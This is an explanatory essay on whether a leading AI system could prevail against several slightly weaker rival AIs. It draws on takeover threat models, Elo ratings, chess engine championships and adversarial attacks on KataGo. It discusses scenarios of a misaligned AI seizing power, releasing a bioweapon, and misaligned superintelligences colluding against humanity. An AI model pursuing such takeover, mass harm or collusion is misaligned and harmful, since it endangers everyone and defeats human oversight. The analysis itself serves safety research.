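# How large a capability lead one AI system needs to prevail against many slightly weaker ones

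## What does it mean for one AI system to prevail against many?

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are building AI systems meant to match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, and their best systems tend to have similar abilities. Some researchers worry that such a system could be *misaligned* (pursuing goals its makers never intended) and could try to take power. Others worry more about a perfectly obedient system whose owner wants to dominate everyone else. In either case, the harm depends a good deal on the obstacles the system faces.

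Many people expect other AI systems to keep the strongest one in check. They argue that it will face several systems that are almost as capable and together have more computers, money and machinery, so it won't be able to dominate them. Others reply that a modest advantage in ability can decide a contest, in which case the opponents' combined resources are a poor guide to who would win. The disagreement affects decisions such as whether to spread powerful AI widely or keep it in a few hands.

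The *leader* is the single most capable AI system. A *rival* is one of the slightly weaker systems facing it, and a *coalition* is a set of rivals acting together against the leader, with or without humans. The *capability margin* is how far the leader is ahead of each rival on some named scale. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. A successful raid doesn't qualify, because the advantage has to last. An actor can also have this advantage without using it. Using it might produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his definition of the term as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any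 threat to its own supremacy.

### The case for safety in numbers

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, summarizes the optimists' view in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). If a race produces several very capable AIs at roughly the same time, the first may be able to beat any one of the others, but it cannot beat a good fraction of them at once. Millidge compares this to empire-building video games like *Civilization*, where a larger empire produces more science and more soldiers, which help it grow further. A human playing against the computer can usually win this way. Among several human players the strategy tends to fail, because the others see where this growth will lead and join forces against whoever is ahead.

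*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter route. Very advanced AI might well give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over competitors who have today's systems, and still give none over competitors who are only slightly behind. Base rates lend this some support. Wealth among people, power among countries and revenue among companies are all very unequal, yet a single holder with more than 80% of the total is rare. (The choice of comparison matters, though. Among biological species, one has ended up in charge of most of the planet.)

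The most concrete version comes from *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, the leading AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leader's abilities grow rapidly in this story while everyone else's stay roughly where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings. He guesses that such measures could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20, combining a factor of 4 from cleaner air, 3 from people learning at once that they are infected, and 1.5 from better immune defenses. He applies the same reasoning to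 persuasion, where a person facing a superhuman persuader should have a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" working on their behalf.

Buterin's argument depends on the other systems being only "slightly less" capable than the leader. He writes that defense is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. The argument also depends on there being local security forces that the leader doesn't already control, and defenses that it can't hack all at once.

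### The case that a small lead is enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues against the optimists' view by applying chess's Elo ratings to countries and alliances. In chess, a 400-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 90% of the time. Germany in 1939 might rate some 400 points above Poland, and the Axis powers in 1941 some 300 below the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo mainly claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years before. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, thirty years of progress at that era's pace would take between four months and three years. Kokotajlo gave a chance of 30% or more that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take a decisive strategic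 advantage.

The ratings are guesses, and Kokotajlo disclaims any expertise as a historian. A bigger difficulty here is that a lead worth thirty years of military technology is a large capability lead, even if rivals are only a short time behind. The argument shows how a short delay could amount to an enormous capability margin, but not that a small margin is enough to prevail.

Time is also the currency in a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein on what they call the *polarity problem*: whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several. They would prefer several. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, that is, of sharing humanity's values. With one survivor, humanity has a 10% chance of a friend in charge. With a large population, about a tenth of the systems will be on humanity's side, which may be enough to bargain with (though people might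 also die in the crossfire of a long conflict among AIs). Their model is less cheerful than their preference. Let A be the time the first system needs to prepare an attack, D the time the second needs to prepare a defense, and L the lag between the two. The first system ends up alone whenever

A < L + D.

If defenses take longer to prepare than attacks, the first system wins even with no lag. With average values of 60 for the lag, 6 for preparing the attack and 3 for preparing the defense, and modest uncertainty around each, the first system is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 and the attack takes 30, with the defense still at 3, it wins about 0.3% of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward thinking that attacks can be prepared quickly, based on cybersecurity research. When each side has the resources to find only one flaw in a system, the defender is unlikely to find and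 fix the one the attacker found. Heavy spending on defense may reverse the attacker's advantage.

In this model, strength matters only through its effect on the three times. An attack works if and only if it comes before the defense is ready. The number of rivals is not in the inequality either, but having more of them helps because it shortens the lag.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a few rogue AIs might defeat a majority of good ones. He is responding to the optimists' popular claim that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good ones would win because there are more good people. Bengio answers that an owner's goodwill doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI, and that attackers can choose a weapon that favors them. For example, an attacker could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, leaving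 the defenders to look for a cure while it spreads. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons for fear of infecting their own side, but this wouldn't deter a rogue AI.

Kokotajlo (2025) replied to Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He conceded that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular plan of attack, including one using bioweapons. But the stronger system may think of a plan the defenders missed, or sabotage their countermeasures, and Kokotajlo judged that "a six-month lead is probably too big of a lead". He would find it more reassuring to have several companies within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the same thread, thought six months sounded fine because he expected both the rollout of physical infrastructure and an AI takeover to take years.

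Other objections in the thread concern whether the defenders exist. Abram Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AIs have already allied, so the defensive technology would have to come from the systems it is meant to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist who had not yet read Buterin's essay, responded to such hopes in general by asking why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. That would also defeat the plan in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* to play such systems off against each other. Whether rivals would combine against the leader is a separate question from whether they would win if they did.

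### What counts as prevailing

The people in this debate often have different contests in mind, and a draw means something different in each.

Lasting control is the most demanding form of victory. The leader has to overcome every rival able to resist it and then keep them all subdued, so a stalemate is a win for the coalition. Millidge expects something like a stalemate, in which a handful of AIs of unequal power form alliances that keep any one of them from winning, perhaps indefinitely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality also concerns lasting control, since they define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers a victim who has no defense ready.

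A leader might instead want one particular thing, such as to steal a competitor's model, corrupt its training, release a pathogen, or get a law passed or blocked. It can succeed at any of these and remain a long way from running the world. A stalemate defeats a leader that needs a change, but it is enough for one that only wants to block a new safety rule. Bengio's pathogen example shows why a single objective can be bad enough, since mass death doesn't require the killer to govern anybody afterwards. Buterin's best point is that the defenders don't need a clean victory, because a high chance of even partial failure may deter an AI that already has a comfortable position to lose. This deterrent works much less well on an AI that expects its rivals to shut it down anyway.

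Prevailing can also mean just surviving. The coalition tries to shut the leader down, and the leader only has to keep running somewhere. A stalemate then counts as success for the leader, while the coalition has to find every copy. How much the leader's survival matters depends on what happens next. Millidge compares rogue AIs to criminals, who exist in every society without dominating it, and thinks that a large enough share of aligned AIs could contain a rogue unless attack is much easier than defense. But a rogue that is still improving faster than its pursuers may not stay contained.

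The evidence that a leading AI system would lose a war of conquest against five rivals is little help in judging whether those rivals could eliminate it or stop it from doing one terrible thing.

### Better minds and more of them

A leader can be ahead in *quality*, by thinking better and finding plans the others miss, or in *quantity*, by having more copies, computing power, money or machines. The two are easy to confuse in AI because one system can run as many copies. Bengio estimates that one trained system with the skills of a top AI researcher would yield hundreds of thousands of copies working nonstop. The numbers in "one against five" therefore refer to decision-makers rather than workers, and a leader that owned most of the world's chips could have more workers than its five rivals combined.

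Gianluca Calcagni's *Can AI quantity beat AI quality* (2024) compares the two in a toy game where AIs steal coins from one another. Each of N simple AIs has a chance p of stealing one coin per turn, and one advanced AI has a chance q of stealing C coins. On average, the simple AIs together steal Np coins per turn and the advanced AI steals Cq, so neither side wins in general. The result depends heavily on C, and the game gives no basis for choosing its value. The game also assumes that cooperating AIs can add up their Elo ratings, which is strange because two club players rated 1500 do not make a player rated 3000.

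A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, a post arguing against AI doom, suggested that the chance of a takeover depends mostly on how capable an agent is relative to the others, and much less on its absolute level. That seems right, but "slightly weaker" has no definite meaning until we specify how capability is measured. Suppose one system answers 99 questions out of 100 correctly and another answers 90. The weaker system's score is 91% of the stronger one's, but it makes ten times as many mistakes. Ratios of chess ratings are no better, because only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 2520 has 90% of the rating of a player rated 2800. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would raise that figure to 93% without changing any predicted result.

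### One leader and five rivals

Very different kinds of evidence are easier to compare using a single case, such as one leader against five rivals that each have 90% of its strength. "Strength" means something different for chess ratings, piece handicaps, pooled votes, armies and alliances, and working through the same case for each shows how much the answer depends on which meaning is used.

Two of the models above define prevailing differently. In Calcagni's game, suppose each rival is 90% as likely as the leader to make a theft. If every theft is worth one coin, the coalition of five rivals takes an average of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 coins for each one the leader takes. The leader breaks even only if its own thefts are worth 4.5 coins each.

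If the 90% is read as working speed, it can be put into Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality. Suppose preparing an attack takes as much work as preparing a defense, and everyone starts on the same day. If the leader needs nine days, each rival needs ten. The leader can then attack a day before any rival's defense is ready, whether there is one rival or five, as long as each works alone. If five rivals could divide the work perfectly, their defense would be ready in two days.

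## How does a rating gap translate into a chance of winning?

Chess players have a well-tested way to convert a lead in ability into a chance of winning. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised it, and FIDE, the world chess federation, has used it since 1970. Each player has an *Elo rating*, a number based on past results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 10 for established top players and 40 for newcomers (Berg, 2020, *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*). Players who score better than expected gain points until their expected scores match their results.

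A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the *expected score* is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. For a player who is d points ahead, *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), a paper from a FIDE commission, gives it as

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The formula is easier to think about as odds. If each player has a strength of 10^(rating/400), then, ignoring draws, a player with strength s beats one with strength t with probability s/(s + t). The odds of winning equal the *strength ratio* s/t, which is 10^(d/400) for a gap of d points, so every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

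| Rating gap (points) | Strength ratio | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 1.33 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 | 99.0% |

For small gaps, every seven or so points of rating add one percentage point to the expected score. The gain has to slow as the gap widens, because at that rate a 400-point gap would give an expected score of 108%. The first 400 points add 41 percentage points, and the next 400 add only 8. Those 8 can still matter a great deal, because they cut the weaker player's chances from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101.

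### A rival with 90% of the leader's strength

In the running example, the leader has a strength of 1 and each rival 0.9. Against one rival the leader's expected score is 1/1.9, or about 53%, which corresponds to a gap of 18 points. (A rival with 90% of the leader's *rating* would do much worse: at 2520 against 2800, it would score only 17%.)

An 18-point lead is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in a player's performance. The Elo formula follows from a model in which each player's performance in a game is sampled at random from a bell-like curve, and the higher performance wins. In Berg's version, a player rated 2500 performs between 2229 and 3049 about 95% of the time, a range about 45 times as wide as the leader's margin. If no games were drawn, it would take about 1,400 games for the leader's surplus of wins to be two standard errors above an even score.

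The leader's margin is also smaller than the advantage of moving first. Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more and found that having the white pieces was worth about 35 points. The leader would therefore score about 58% with White and 48% with Black.

All of this applies to one rival at a time. Individual ratings don't measure how well rivals work together. Adding up the five rivals' strengths would give odds of 4.5 to 1 against the leader, but whether their strengths would add in this way is a guess.

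### How well the formula fits real games

For human players, the formula works well at small gaps, but at large ones the underdog does better than it predicts. Berg gives the example of a player rated 2400 who has White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872. The formula gives this player 6%, while Berg's correction for color and rating gap raises it to about 15%. Carlsen's rating is at the far edge of the data, so the exact figure is doubtful. But *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, found something similar in the last ten years of elite games: players rated 2700 scored worse against opponents below 2600 than the formula predicts.

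Chess programs show the opposite pattern. In nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2900, Berg found that favorites did better than predicted. For a 3400 program playing White against a 3200 program, the correction is worth 119 points, roughly a third of which is the usual advantage of playing White. This raises the 3400 program's expected score from 76% to about 86%. Berg doesn't explain the reversal. It may be specific to chess programs, and it makes hardly any difference at a gap of 18 points. Still, it is some reason for caution in applying human upset rates to contests between AIs.

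### What the rating leaves out

A rating compares a player with a particular pool of opponents under particular rules. The program ratings in Berg's data go up to 3496, but they come from games in which programs play only each other, at 15 minutes for every 40 moves. Carlsen earned his rating against people, so subtracting it from a program's rating doesn't predict how the two would do against each other. Kokotajlo's ratings for Germany and Poland in 1939 weren't calculated from games. An AI system could also be 18 points ahead of a rival at finding software flaws and well behind it at persuading people, so a single figure for its lead would be an average over tasks that somebody has to choose.

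Luck reduces rating gaps, so a small gap in a contest with a lot of luck may reflect a large difference in skill. Suppose that skill decides half of all games and a coin toss decides the rest. A player whose skill would otherwise give a 400-point lead would then score 70% instead of 91%, which corresponds to a lead of 151 points. Even a player who won every game decided by skill would score only 75%, so no measured lead could exceed 191 points. The running example's 18-point lead would shrink to 9.

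The depth of the game matters too. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The zero of an Elo scale is normally arbitrary, but an existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play to zero. On the fitted curves, a player who moves at random is about 240 points below perfect play on the smallest board and about 1,860 below it on the largest. That is 270 points for each step in board size, although the paper's text gives 500. If 200 points counts as one level of skill, random and perfect play are about one level apart on the 3 × 3 board and about nine apart on the 9 × 9 board.

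Near the top of such a scale, extra skill stops changing results because play is already close to perfect. This is called *saturation*. A leader can't be 400 points ahead of a rival who is 50 points short of perfection. Real conflicts presumably have many more levels of skill than Hex, which widens the possible gap, but they also involve more luck, which narrows it.

An expected score also doesn't show how many games are drawn. A player can score 60% by winning 60 games and losing 40, or by winning 20, drawing 80 and never losing. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games* gives the example of a 2600 player with White against a 2550 player. Adding 35 points for playing White gives the stronger player an expected score of 62%. Players at this level draw about 60% of games against their equals and slightly fewer against weaker opponents, so the post breaks the 62% down into 35.6% wins, 52.8% draws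 and 11.6% losses. The stronger player wins only about a third of the games, but about three times as many as the weaker player.

With a draw rate of 60%, the leader in the running example would beat a given rival in about 23% of games, lose 17% and draw the rest. The same 18-point rating gap therefore gives it a 23% chance of success if it needs an outright win and an 83% chance if it only needs to avoid losing. Draws are even more common among the strongest programs, which makes the expected score an even poorer guide to outright wins.

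### When the order of strength breaks down

Strength ratios multiply. If A beats B at odds of 10 to 1, and B beats C at 10 to 1, the formula gives A odds of 100 to 1 against C. This assumes *transitivity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Jones calls this assumption the central limitation of the Elo system. Suppose three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts even odds for every match, although each result is certain.

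Researchers had some reason to think that strong players of serious games were safe from this, because Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known counterexample, an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

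Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new network from scratch by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with an early version and moving to stronger ones as it improved. This adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which induced KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo did not detect that the ring itself could be captured until it was too late to save it. The second adversary won about 97% of games when KataGo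 searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%. Its training took less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

Under the Elo formula, an adversary that scores 97% against one of the best Go players in existence has a lead of about 600 points over that player. The same adversary loses to human amateurs, so no single rating can describe both results.

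A slightly weaker rival may be able to stop the leader if it finds one weakness it can exploit reliably. Once one rival finds such a weakness, the others in a coalition can copy it, which is an advantage the rating formula doesn't include. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the ring strategy without any help from a computer, and the strategy also worked against other Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

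However, the conditions favored the attackers. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and KataGo didn't change while they practiced. Rivals can probe a leader that anyone can use or download, but they would find it harder to probe one that its developer keeps private and updates every week. The leader can also look for weaknesses in its rivals, so non-transitivity makes the outcome less predictable without clearly favoring the coalition.

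### Attempts to fix the Go programs

The ring strategy is simple enough to explain to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend a superhuman program against it, and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest one. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) started from positions containing such rings. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new version of the ring attack that beat the December 2023 program in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. According to their summary, *Beyond the Board*, this fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. The developers added examples of the new attack to the training data, but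 another adversary then beat the May 2024 program in 56% of games, even at 65,536 positions. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo unnecessarily gives away two stones.

The second defense was an arms race of nine rounds. In each, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, usually more than 95% of the time. But the last adversary, which had about a quarter as much training as KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary with less than 5% of KataGo's training won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defense therefore did make it harder for adversaries with little training to beat KataGo when it searched more positions.

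Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board and so might miss a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

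Defending against any one fixed attack took relatively little computing power. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender to resist them. The attackers still won because they moved last and needed only one working attack. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring positions vary enormously, depending on the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and much else. These positions are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough.

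Later work has reduced the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, this cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. The new network handles such positions better, but they didn't train a new adversary against it, and newly trained adversaries had defeated the earlier defenses.

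In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that, thanks to more hand-made examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He considers the underlying problem unsolved because some unusual combination of features will still fool the network, whereas people can often grasp the idea from a few examples. KataGo moved to a transformer design in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Greater strength alone is weak evidence that KataGo is now safe from adversarial attacks, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer also played at a professional level and still lost most of its games to an adversary trained against it.

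## Does a lead still win games among the strongest chess and Go programs?

The best chess and Go programs are far stronger than people. When two of the best chess programs play a long game from the normal starting position, they almost always draw, even if one is better, because neither makes a mistake large enough to lose. In Go, a better program can still beat a slightly worse one. Comparing the two games helps show when a capability lead produces wins.

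### Draws between chess programs

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which started in 2010, is the unofficial world championship for chess programs, also called *engines*. The engines play on powerful hardware with plenty of time, and the best two meet in a final that now lasts 100 games. The table shows six of these finals, with the rating gap that the Elo formula gives for each score. Stockfish won all but the first. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists Stockfish's results.

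| Final | Winner and runner-up | Winner's wins, draws, losses | Rating gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Komodo, Stockfish | 9, 89, 2 | 24 |
| 2018–19 | Stockfish, Leela | 10, 81, 9 | 3 |
| Mid-2020 | Stockfish, Leela | 23, 61, 16 | 24 |
| 2021 | Stockfish, Leela | 19, 74, 7 | 42 |
| 2025 | Stockfish, Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 53 |
| Early 2026 | Stockfish, Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 63 |

Draws fell from 89 to 36 in about ten years, even as the engines became much stronger. The organizers also changed how the games start, so the drop may not mean that a lead has come to matter more.

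In its early years, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) looked for balanced openings that had produced few draws, according to a post in the forum thread *The Superfinal*. It now chooses openings that favor one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colors, so neither gets an unfair advantage over the match. On its page about openings, TCEC explains that very strong, closely matched engines would draw nearly 90% of their games without biased openings. If 95 of 100 games were draws, the champion might have three wins to the runner-up's two, and the title would depend mostly on luck.

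Noomen, who has chosen the openings for the finals since 2016, describes two test matches played without this help in *TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available* (2021). In the first, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (an engine that learned chess by playing against itself) started from the normal position and drew all 100 games. In the second, they started from roughly balanced openings, drew 96 games and won two each.

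The final of 2020–21 comes close to a controlled experiment, because the same two engines played throughout while Noomen arranged the openings from the least to the most unbalanced. According to Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, each engine won five of the first 70 games, and Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and lost three. The share of games with a winner rose from 14% to 40%. Stockfish's measured lead also rose from zero to 70 rating points, though luck could account for much of that, since the last part had only 12 decisive games. A comparison with the mid-2020 final provides some further evidence. Noomen had found its openings a bit too extreme and made them milder for 2020–21, and draws rose from 61 to 78.

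Since then the openings have become more extreme again. Engines express an advantage as a number, roughly in pawns, and the normal starting position is worth about 0.15 to 0.20 to White. Most openings in the 2025 final gave one side an advantage of 0.90 to 1.10, which Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes as the edge between a win and a draw. (Engines differ in how they calculate these numbers, so figures from different years aren't strictly comparable.)

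The individual results in Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* can be used to estimate how much of the fall in draws comes from the openings. The first half of the 2026 final used 25 openings. In 11 of them the engines traded wins, each winning with the better side. Five openings produced two draws. Stockfish got a win and a draw from each of eight openings, and Reckless did so from one. The traded wins make up 22 of the 31 decisive games. Each pair adds the same to the score as two draws, and counting them as draws gives 41 draws in 50 games, or 82%, almost exactly the draw rate of the 2018–19 final.

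The 2021 final supports the same conclusion. The engines traded wins in only two of its 50 openings, and one engine outscored the other in 22 (44%). In the first half of the 2026 final, one engine outscored the other in 9 of 25 openings (36%). Decisive games became more than twice as common, but openings in which one engine outscored the other did not become more common. The unbalanced openings therefore seem to explain essentially all of the fall in draws. If anything, this understates their effect, since Stockfish would presumably have drawn many of its other wins too from level positions.

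For the same reason, the rise from 24 rating points in 2015 to 63 in 2026 doesn't mean that the leader's margin in skill has nearly tripled. The later finals gave the stronger engine many more chances to show its skill. Luck can also move the result of a 100-game match by ten or twenty rating points either way.

### What the stronger engine does with its lead

In all eight openings where Stockfish came out ahead of Reckless, it won with White and drew with Black. Neither engine won both games of any opening, and as far as the results show, neither won a game from the worse side. The same was true in the 2026 Premier Division, the league that decides who reaches the final. Norm Pollock, a poster in the forum thread *TCEC S29 division P started*, counted 91 wins in 224 games, all by White.

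Even the best engine can't win from a bad position against a good opponent. But it can draw some bad positions that its opponent would lose, and win some good positions that its opponent would only draw. A small lead in strength matters in these positions because the opening has already put one side so close to losing that one more inaccuracy decides the game, whereas the same inaccuracy from a level start still leaves a draw.

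At the 2015 draw rate, the running example's leader, 18 points ahead of each rival, would win 8% of its games against any one of them and lose 3%. At the 2026 draw rate, it would win 35% and lose 29%. The 2026 rate is therefore better for a leader that needs an outright win, which becomes more than four times as likely, but worse for one that only needs to avoid losing, because its chance of doing so falls from 97% to 71%.

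Small leads do win championships. Stockfish's title in 2026 was its twelfth in a row. But a championship goes to the program with more points after 100 games, and losing doesn't weaken a program for the next season.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players take days over each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. This is probably the closest anyone comes to perfect chess, and winning has become very hard.

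Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence chess championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. The champion in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, played from 2009 to 2011, had six wins and ten draws. In ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015, three wins and 13 draws were enough. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with two wins and no losses, and Edwards (2023) says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of those wins came from a clerical error.

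The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins were awarded because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the tournament, and the ten players who received them shared the world title (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2025). Nobody won a game through play in almost three years. The next final may go the same way. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026).

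According to Edwards, a hard-working player could find good moves that engines missed, until the latest engines removed those opportunities. In 2017, Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move on move 12. The move seems at first to lose a piece, and both people and engines had missed its strength. When Edwards later checked these old games with modern engines, almost all of them contained serious errors. In the 32nd final, by contrast, Edwards spent 37 moves maneuvering to force a single black pawn forward one square. Forcing it forward another square would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is enough for the opponent to claim a draw.

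Equal skill from using the same software wouldn't by itself explain why correspondence players draw, because two equally bad players can still beat each other. A tournament with almost no wins suggests that the players hardly ever make a losing mistake, or that nobody notices when they do. Mistakes could go unnoticed because opponents who rely on the same engine share its blind spots. But Stockfish and Leela work quite differently, and they still drew all 100 of their games from the normal start.

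Draw rates this high limit how large a lead can appear in the results. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. Even a player who won all of the remaining 2% would score only 51%, which corresponds to a lead of 7 rating points. Such results therefore couldn't show the 18-point lead in the running example.

Some difference in skill may remain, and a finer scoring scale might reveal it. Nickel organized a tournament, starting in November 2025, to try a scoring system devised by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5 points to 0. A draw scores 3 to 1 in favor of the player with more material at the end, or 2 to 2 if neither has more. A player can therefore gain from an advantage too small to win the game. Real conflicts often work this way too. A leader that can't defeat its rivals might still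 end up with somewhat more of the world's computing power or territory than they do.

### Why a lead still shows in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. Black moves first, and White gets a few points in compensation, usually including a half point to prevent draws. Results can still saturate without draws. If both players were perfect, the same color would win every game, so a match in which each player had each color equally often would be tied. The players would trade wins, as Stockfish and Reckless did.

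A lead still wins games in Go, partly because Go programs are further from perfect play than chess programs, and partly because half a point is enough to win. Chess has a wide *drawing margin*, meaning a player can be somewhat behind and still draw, so a small advantage usually doesn't win the game. Go has no such margin, so tiny differences in the quality of each move add up over a game of 200 or 300 moves.

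A match in July 2026 shows how. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, faced KataGo with a head start of two stones. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, two stones are worth about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly but won the second by 4.5 points. He then took the match by winning the third by 11.5, as 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported. In the second game, then, KataGo made up about 12.5 of its 17-point deficit. Spread over roughly 145 moves, that is less than a tenth of a point per move. (It's only a rough measure of the gap, since a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety.)

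Shin planned to leave KataGo less room to catch up in the second game. He opened with a long, well-studied sequence that settled a large part of the board early, so fewer decisions remained in which KataGo's greater skill could make a difference. A weaker side can do the same in other contests if it starts ahead and can lock in its advantage.

Two stones may understate KataGo's lead over people. 羊城晚报 reports that Shin had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns. In official games on even terms, the earlier program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, then beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. So a program already stronger than one of the best human players could still lose every game to a stronger program. A poster in the Go forum thread *Anyone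 else looking forward to this?* puts the best current programs at least two stones above AlphaGo, even on ordinary home computers.

### How far Go programs are from perfect play

The volunteers who train KataGo added another strong network in March 2026, and its newest networks have provisional ratings above 14,000. These ratings only compare KataGo's networks with one another, so they don't measure how much stronger a Go program could still become.

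Nobody can compute perfect play for a whole game of Go. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) therefore compares KataGo's play with a solver's on endgame puzzles whose special structure lets the solver find the best move and the exact score. We can only guess how close KataGo comes to perfect play over a full game. Go players used to say that a top professional would need a handicap of about three stones against God. If that was right, and Shin needs two against KataGo, then KataGo is only about one stone short of perfection. But the saying is older than the programs, and people who had never seen play much better than their own were in a poor position to judge.

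The attacks on KataGo described earlier are evidence of a much larger gap between KataGo and perfect play. A perfect player would win every game in which it had the favored color, so no opponent could beat it in more than half the games of a match with colors split evenly. Wang and colleagues' adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. KataGo may be within a stone or two of perfect play in the positions that normally arise and still play very badly in a few unusual ones.

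### Is the real world anywhere near this ceiling?

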